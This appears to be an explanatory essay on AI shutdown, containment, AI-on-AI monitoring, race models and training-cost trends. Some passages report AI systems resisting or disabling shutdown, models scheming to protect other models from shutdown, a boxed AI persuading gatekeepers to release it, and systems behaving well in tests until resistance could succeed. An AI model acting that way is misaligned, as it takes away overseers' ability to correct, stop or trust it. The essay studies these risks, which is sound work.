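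Their model covers a single decision, in which the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. They warn that a robot with other ways to find out might have a reason to disable the switch and investigate for itself. The result also depends heavily on the robot starting out with the human's good as its goal. Omohundro's chess robot would learn nothing about winning at chess from a human who reached for the switch, so the result gives it no reason to wait. Builders still have to produce a system with the right goal.

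### Who has to prove what

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this last step is less of an obstacle than the pessimists believe. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that should make a system more worried that carrying on will end in disaster, and even a system with fairly imperfect goals may not want a disaster. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that doesn't always do what Thorstad wants, "but he will not eat me." The dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but it drops the thing when told to.

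Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument by the DeepMind researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation it never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the many goals that would have produced the same good behaviour in training. If one of these goals favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely goal that favours carrying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. With nine such states, at most about one goal in ten favours shutdown.

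The mathematics is fine, but Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't be undecided about stealing an unattended albino snake. Large models also learn general ideas, such as theft, that carry over to new cases. This is a good objection to using the result as a forecast for today's models, but it doesn't show how far a particular system's training will carry over once it becomes much more capable.

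Thorstad is right that the pessimists haven't proved their case. But anyone who relies on builders to restrain a superintelligence also needs evidence that they could, and a gap in the pessimists' argument isn't evidence of that.

### No general test for harm

A builder might check that the system will do no harm before running it, rather than depend on its goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proved that no procedure can make this check for every possible program.

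Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

The proof then goes like this:

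1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect harm checker. Give it any program and any input, and it always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether running that program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm first runs T on I, sealed off from the world. When T has finished, HaltHarm does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. So HaltHarm is harmful if T halts, and harmless if T runs forever.
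4. Give HaltHarm to the harm checker. Its answer also reveals whether T halts. Since this works for every T and I, the harm checker solves the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control procedure stops it when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input can be as complicated as the state of the world. A control procedure for such a machine would need a perfect harm checker.

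Their title claims much more than this. The theorem shows that no single procedure works for all programs, but a builder has to deal with only one program and can choose which one to write. For example, we can tell that a program that only prints "hello" will stop without solving the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and are confident "for all practical purposes" that nothing terrible will happen. But Alfonseca and colleagues aren't sure that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence.

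The theorem also rules out only a checker that never passes a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. A cautious builder could instead use a checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe, which no theorem rules out. That checker would reject many harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones.

One of the paper's examples has since become an argument for the other side. To show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze, Alfonseca and colleagues described "busy beavers", very simple machines that run for as long as possible before they stop. In 2016 there were about 40 machines with five internal states that nobody could prove would run forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved this part of it by working through the machines one at a time.

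Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AIs and suggest building only AIs that anyone can check. If every component provably has some safety property, and every way of combining components preserves it, then the finished system has the property too. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network already meets that condition, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each output. If every run stops, an inspector could in principle test every possible input, but an input of just 1,000 bits, about as long as a text message, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values, far too many to test in practice.

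Melo and colleagues therefore propose a less demanding method, in which a judging program checks each output and a harmless output replaces any that fails. This works for any AI that always stops, provided that the judging program can detect harm. But if the output is the cancer drug from Alexander's story of the machine in the cave, the program would have to predict what an unfamiliar chemical will do to millions of people. The obstacle is then a lack of medical knowledge rather than the halting problem.

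In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) disputes a second argument for the same conclusion, which relies on Rice's theorem. The theorem holds that no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Fox replies that containment also depends partly on how a machine computes, which the theorem doesn't cover. Two machines might give identical answers while only one exposes dangerous information as it works. His objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm construction, and he still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because of five role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release it in three. Those results are worrying evidence about gatekeepers, but they have no bearing on computability.

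### The case that builders can manage it

Optimists can accept the true parts of these arguments and still expect restraint to work, partly because builders choose what to build. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that people who expect AIs to cling to life are thinking of animals. It says evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but engineers can give an AI goals that are conditional and under outside control. Even Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

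Bengio agrees that nobody should design a survival instinct into an AI. He thinks the safest kind would have no agency at all and would only answer questions, without pursuing goals in the world. Most of the chess-robot argument would not apply to such an AI. But the design wouldn't restrain other people, who can easily turn a question-answering system into an agent, as hobbyists did in 2023 with a program called Auto-GPT.

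Language models may also have made it easier to give an AI reasonable goals. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, now a fairly old model, and it refused, explaining that the point was to save lives. Builders don't have to write out every human value if the model has already learned what people mean. Bengio answers that a system can understand what people want without doing it. A refusal in a chat is mostly evidence of understanding, and there is much less evidence about how a system acts when it has real power.

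Engineers can also train systems directly to accept shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes a simple grid game like those they used, in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to get five moves instead of two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. The specially trained agents press it only about half the time but play well however many moves they get, so the training works in this small world. But they would still skip the button half the time even if pressing it let them collect a thousand extra coins. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is worth accepting unless resistance to shutdown is a serious danger. A builder may have an effective way to restrain its system and decide not to use it because a less restrained system earns more.

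Optimists can also argue that AI systems could watch other AI systems. Omohundro suggested this himself in a talk at Stanford in October 2007, part of which a member of Katja Grace's reading group later transcribed. He thought that humans probably couldn't monitor machines that think faster than they do, "but AIs could monitor AIs." He imagined a large population of humans and AIs living under a kind of constitution. Each would want to obey the law and have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. He said that the thinking on this was just beginning and needed help from economists, psychologists and sociologists.

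This suggestion deals with the weakest point of the off-switch game, the human's error rate. A watcher that understands the plan can catch mistakes that a person would miss, and there can be many watchers. If three watchers each notice a harmful act 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one harmful act in a thousand. But copies of one model with the same blind spots may all miss the same one in ten, in which case the second and third add nothing. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, so watchers may not be neutral either.

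Bengio supports using safe AIs against dangerous ones. He thinks a large and varied set of them would help if they are about as intelligent as the system they oppose, but adds that somebody has to build the safe ones first. Alfonseca and colleagues note that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee zero risk from another. Those limits matter less in practice, because a check can be useful without a guarantee, as auditors are to banks. A builder who starts with trustworthy AIs a little weaker than the new system could use them to help check it, and might be able to repeat the process with each generation.

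That plan depends on capability growing in small steps. If each new system is only a little better than the last, builders can find its faults while they are still easy to fix. Bengio recalls that within months of ChatGPT's release, people had found ways around its restrictions on insulting or violent speech. This was embarrassing, but nobody lost control of anything important, and developers learned early that their restrictions were weak. Bengio accepts that slow enough growth would give people and institutions a chance to adapt.

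Gradual progress has a drawback, which follows from Tarsney's conclusion about agents close to absolute power. A weak system has little to gain by resisting its builders, so it may behave well in every test whatever its goals are. The same goals could lead to very different behaviour once resistance has a good chance of success. Good behaviour across several generations of systems is therefore evidence, but weaker evidence about the first system that could resist successfully.

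Bengio worries most that AI progress won't continue in small steps. Somebody might find a better algorithm, run it on the enormous amount of existing hardware, and get a system far more intelligent than any before it. Nothing of comparable ability would be available to watch it, and nobody would have experience with anything similar. The people in charge would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and Bengio wants them to follow procedures like those for nuclear material, with a committee instead of a single person deciding what to ask the system in its first tests.

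## Formal models of how capability spreads and why rivals cut safety

A careful first builder of a superintelligence protects people only until somebody else builds one, and it may stop being careful if a rival is close behind. Researchers have modelled both problems mathematically. Their models make it easier to see what the claims about cost and restraint depend on, but they can't predict when a superintelligence will arrive.

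### Why a capability gets cheaper for everyone

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first organisation that has it to others, is the simpler problem. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe it with one formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training. The function f_h converts money into compute, and the same money buys more compute as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts compute into performance, p, and the same compute yields more performance as researchers find better training methods. Performance is something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability, such as writing working code, appears once performance is high enough.

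Both functions improve over time, so the same sum buys better performance next year than it does now. This has two consequences:

- The performance effect: a developer who spends the same amount every year gets a better model every year.
- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less every year. If a billion dollars only just reaches that level today, a billion will overshoot it next year, so a smaller sum will do.

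Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. The large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has moved on to something better. So the best AI may always be something only the richest developers can build, even if nearly anybody will eventually be able to build what the richest have today. If the new capability is dangerous, the large investor will probably meet the danger first, and everyone else will meet it later.

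Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls threefold every year. A developer with a budget of B dollars has to wait

t = ln(1,000,000,000 / B) / ln 3 years.

For a $100 million budget, that is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The table also shows a slower case, in which the cost halves each year.

| Budget | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year | Wait if the cost halves each year |
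|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 10.0 years |
| $10,000 | 10.5 years | 16.6 years |

Each tenfold cut in the budget adds the same 2.1 years, so a developer with a thousandth of the money is only 6.3 years late. Because of the performance effect, the billion-dollar developer can by then pay for a training run that would have cost a trillion dollars at the start.

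Large developers also tend to raise their budgets, which increases their lead but doesn't slow the others down. The million-dollar developer still gets the original capability after 6.3 years, or after 3.9 years if its own budget doubles every year.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, but leading developers keep many of their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy makes costs fall more slowly for outsiders. If their costs fell twofold a year instead of threefold, the developer with a million dollars would wait ten years instead of six.

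The formula also assumes that developers can use only models they trained themselves. If the first builder releases the weights or a thief copies them, the wait could shrink from years to days.

Performance can also reach a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a richer developer now gains almost nothing by improving them. Once the leader is at the ceiling, everybody else catches up. But in a direct contest such as a lawsuit or high-speed trading, the side with a very small advantage may still win nearly everything.

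Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to protect people from the weaker ones that spread later, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. This works less well in fields where attack is easier than defence. A very good protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse model.

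The plan is less likely to work if the dangerous capability is an ability to escape human control, because the leader's own model may be too dangerous to use for defence. A leader that slows down to work on safety also loses some of its advantage. Even if every leading developer correctly judges that a kind of model is uncontrollable and refuses to build it, the cost of building one keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues conclude that an agreed pause among developers probably works only while few of them can build such a model. A long pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they aren't sure that even this would be enough.

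### How long a rich developer stays ahead

In the basic model, the leader always has the better system. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the leader's advantage will eventually become too small to matter.

They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a model with one who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The measure of performance is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next word:

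loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the effective compute, counting better methods as extra compute. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute gets below.

With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the richer developer is using about 70 times as much compute. The gap falls to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the richer developer is then using more than 300,000 times as much compute, and to about 0.01 after twenty. The twenty-year figure is not a realistic forecast, because the richer developer would by then be spending about $110 trillion on a single model, nearly the output of the whole world. However, slower growth in spending would make the gap in later years even smaller.

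Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large differences a "governance window", in which governments have only a few developers to regulate. They admit that their conclusion may not hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they produce themselves. This is a serious limit for any argument about superintelligence, because two models may be nearly equal at predicting human text while one has learned much more that isn't in human text.

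A year later, three of the same researchers and others reconsidered the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They show that the gap between the same two models can shrink on one measure and grow on another. If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the poorer developer always catches up in the long run. If it has no limit, the gap usually lasts. The exceptions are measures that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In base 10, raising compute from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ increases this double logarithm only from 1 to 2.

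If a single mistake makes a many-step task fail, a model that makes mistakes on a fraction ε of steps has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. The following error rates are made up, but they show how the two measures can diverge.

| | Poorer developer's error rate | Richer developer's error rate | Difference in error rate | Poorer developer's longest task | Richer developer's longest task |
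|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.099 points | 693 steps | 69,300 steps |

People who check the work after every few steps will hardly notice the difference between the later models, but it will matter a lot to those who want a model to work on a large project unsupervised.

Fogelson and colleagues think that many dangerous capabilities work like thresholds. For example, once a model can reliably guide a beginner through making a weapon, further improvement may add little danger, and eventually many developers will have such a model. But there is no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can hit or how fast an attack can be, so rich developers may stay ahead in those capabilities.

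Superintelligence is also a threshold, so if shared progress in chips and methods continues for long enough, developers with fixed budgets should eventually cross it too. That weakens the cost claim, but it less clearly weakens the defence claim, because a system can cross the threshold and still be much weaker than the ones guarding against it. None of these models includes a physical limit on how cheap compute can get, and such a limit could stop progress before superintelligence becomes affordable.

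### A race between two teams

The diffusion models treat safety as something that happens outside them. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, it is the main decision. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The rules are:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
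- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety. When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping.

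Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Both teams have chosen safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount d.

1. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ.
2. A win is worth s to it on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains it s × e. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore d × s × e/µ.
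3. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by d. The expected cost is d/2.
4. The teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which gives s = µ/(2e), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams settle at a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins the race half the time, just as it would if both chose complete safety, but complete safety would eliminate the risk of disaster and double each team's expected payoff. However, a team that raises its precautions alone will probably lose the race.

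The next table applies their formulas to two teams and to five. The last three columns give the chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, when each knows only its own, and when each knows every team's.

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill µ | Nobody's | Own only | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
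| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The comparisons between rows are more useful than the numbers themselves, which aren't estimates of real danger because nobody knows how to measure µ or e. Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every column, and so does making skill more important.

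Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. This connects the race to diffusion, because more teams can afford to enter as the cost of a capability falls. But extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, at e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

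Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. The most dangerous race is a close one in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With that knowledge, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so at full enmity (e = 1) a leader that is ahead by 0.1 takes only 10% of the possible precautions.

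### Knowing where the rivals are

If Armstrong and colleagues are right about the effect of knowledge, governments might increase the danger by forcing developers to disclose their progress. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces part of the result to the original model's extreme assumption that a team with any lead, however small, is certain to win. Real research depends partly on luck. When Emery and colleagues made the outcome less certain, teams gained less by cutting corners on safety, and publishing everyone's capability was often safer than letting each team know only its own. Teams that discovered they were close still cut corners, but the harm no longer outweighed the benefit of teams competing less when they discovered they were far apart.

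They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team may have a dangerous system too, and losers tend to be the weaker teams that took more risks. For plausible values, the more the losers' precautions matter, the higher the risk. Each team is also tempted to rely on the others' precautions, as countries rely on each other to cut carbon emissions. This version seems more realistic for a rogue system, which doesn't have to come from the leading company.

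The original race is also over in a single move, while real developers can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

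The firms' behavior depends on how large that risk is. When it is small, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is that both race. When it is large, racing is no longer stable, and the firms pace themselves. A firm that gets ahead eventually pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern is possible. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier.

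So a greater danger can produce more restraint. Even a small risk adds up if the firms never stop racing. At a 1% risk per year, the chance of a disaster within 70 years is about 50%.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. A firm that can develop a better model internally and keep it secret for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking an understanding becomes more tempting. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) concludes that when the danger is high compared with profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to stop first.

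Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge is harmful in a race that nobody can slow down once it has begun. In newer formal models, a firm can respond to what it sees its rivals doing, and knowledge makes restraint possible. These newer models seem closer to the current situation, in which a handful of companies release AI models every few months and follow each other closely. They would fit less well if one company could go from an ordinary AI model to a superintelligence in secret.

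### When a disaster is worse than losing

In the 2013 model, even the most hostile team considers losing only as bad as a disaster. But a disaster might kill everyone, so most governments would presumably rather lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, to be much larger than the value of winning. In its model, two states can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause until they can build a superintelligence safely.

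In a simplified case, two equally capable states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. A state that pauses while the other races always loses.

| | The other state races | The other state pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.85 − 0.15C |
| Pause | −0.15C | 0.5 |

If the other state races, racing is better by 0.425 regardless of C, the harm from a catastrophe, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way. If the other state pauses, pausing is better whenever C is more than about 2.3. Two states that both fear a catastrophe enough would therefore be willing to pause together, but would race if either expected the other to.

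Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust" and find three others in their fuller model. If C is low, both states race. If C is high enough, both pause without needing to trust each other, partly because a state that pauses may still win. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. The main question is whether a state reduces the danger by pausing on its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a pessimistic answer, modeling a winner-takes-all race in which the prospect of a disaster shared by everyone doesn't deter early deployment.

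*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar trap for companies, which divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share they put into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the arrival of AGI to be bad for them on average. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and try to win.

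This weakens the argument that builders will be careful because they would die too. They may understand the danger and still think that stopping alone would do little to reduce it. The same reasoning also offers a less cynical explanation than Vance's for why AI companies ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm removes the penalty for going slowly.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly promise to be cautious, because its rivals should then slow down somewhat and everyone may benefit. They also find that limiting compute can backfire when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm would spend part of any extra resources on safety, making AGI safer when it arrives. Above that number, extra resources make AGI less safe.

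### What people do in the laboratory

All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually play. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, and each unsafe choice made the setback more likely. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

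People did not play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would. People's general attitude to risk, measured by a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. Among 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

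The last two findings come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned, so they need repeating. The setback in the game also hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster in the race models hits everyone. Still, the pattern fits the idea that rivals copy each other's recklessness, and perhaps their caution as well. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models played more extreme strategies than people did in the same game. That could matter if companies start asking AI systems how fast to go.

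### How much slower a common rule would be

Few of these models estimate development time in months. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to do this for three competing companies that start with AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it takes 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

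Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from an example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The model's result is the difference a rule would make. By Gan's formula for arrival times, stretching 18 months to 69 would require each company to cut the share of compute it spends on making its models more capable from 50% to about 0.06%. Progress would continue only because compute keeps doubling every six months.

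Gan estimates that competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The rest comes from each company ignoring the harm its speed does to the others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, that share falls to 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, because Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies chose the assumed speed. If the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that speed.

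In the model, if one company adopts the slow pace alone, the other two slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all three. More safety research doesn't replace slowing down. When every company must put 25% of its compute into safety research but can still race, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. The accord's audits might make development safer, but it doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

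Gan also finds that the race would stop if every company published its discoveries about capability immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some discoveries. Publication would also strengthen the access effect, because anyone outside the three companies could use the discoveries, including foreign rivals and people with no interest in going slowly.

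## What the frontier costs and how fast the cost falls

The leading AI developers more than triple their spending on training each year, while the cost of repeating what they did a year earlier falls at least as fast. The cost claim can therefore be true of the newest models but not of slightly older ones.

### The bill for a frontier model

*Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The gap between the two is a factor of about 1.4 a year (5 divided by 3.5). Cheaper chips explain most of it, since a dollar buys nearly 1.5 times as much computing each year.

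The leading companies don't publish what a single model costs, but we can estimate it roughly. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a 10,000-fold increase gives 3 × 10²⁷. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, so the whole site would need about two months to train the model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If Colossus 2 cost about that much and lasts five years, using it for two months costs its owner about $1.4 billion.

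Someone without a data centre would probably pay more. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from a much smaller developer, prices a run with half of GPT-3's compute at about half a million dollars. At that rate, 3 × 10²⁷ operations would cost nearly $10 billion. So the final training run of a frontier model probably costs between one and ten billion dollars, excluding failed experiments and salaries.

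Developers also need compute for those experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on chips, data centres and the like at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Few organisations compete at this level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put six developers in the top tier of a public ranking in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Dozens of governments and large companies could find a few billion dollars to join them, but they would also need chips, engineers and experience, which take time to get. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. After studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit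 on the growth of frontier compute.

Costs can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. Four more years at that rate would turn a $1.4 billion training run into a $210 billion one. Once spending growth slows, the leaders will lose one of their advantages, while their older abilities will keep getting cheaper for everyone else to match.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

Epoch measures hardware progress by how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter, adjusted for inflation. This figure has risen 49% a year since 2023, but so unevenly that a single year's data could easily give the wrong trend. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

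Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it has no price tag. Researchers collect models whose training compute and performance they know, fit a curve to them, and work out how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, sets three estimates side by side:

- Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months.
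- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which means halving every 6 months.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and others, estimated about threefold a year, which means halving every 7½ months.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei's figure is a guess, *The Price of Progress* studied the cost of running models rather than training them, and Epoch's 95% range was about 5 to 14 months.

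Chips and methods improve together, so their effects on cost multiply. The table combines several halving times with chips that get 1.49 times cheaper every year, and shows how long the cost of a $1 billion training run would take to fall to $1 million.

| Compute needed halves every | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain including chips | From $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 7.0 years |
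| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.2-fold | 4.8 years |
| 7½ months | 3.0-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years |
| 6 months | 4.0-fold | 6.0-fold | 3.9 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 7.9-fold | 3.3 years |

If these rates continue, a medium-sized company could afford today's frontier training run well within a decade. But the table assumes that outsiders learn the leaders' methods and that those methods work equally well for everyone.

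The second assumption is doubtful. In other experiments from 2025, Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their small-scale tests, the main innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated from other studies that untested innovations added less than another 10-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. A developer with a small budget therefore gains less from the same published methods than a developer with a large one.

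Magic's results are better news for small developers, because they show that a company without a giant data centre can evidently find better methods by itself. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. That reduction would take three and a half years if the compute needed fell threefold each year. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through the later rounds of training. The $4 million doesn't cover the research behind the method, though, and a developer still has to turn a base model into a capable agent.

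### The 13-fold fall is in the price of use

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye compared the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of computing has fallen only about a sixth as fast.

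All of these figures are for using a model, not for building it. A company can spend billions of dollars on training and still sell answers very cheaply, because it spreads the training cost over so many of them. At Luna's price, $1.4 billion would buy 3.5 trillion answers. The 13-fold figure therefore shows roughly how quickly a given ability becomes cheap to use once somebody has a model with that ability, but we can't use it to predict when a small company will be able to train its own superintelligence.

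Even for use, the 13-fold figure is an average of quite different rates. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They also fall fastest when an ability is new, about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer an ability can briefly charge extra, until competitors arrive.

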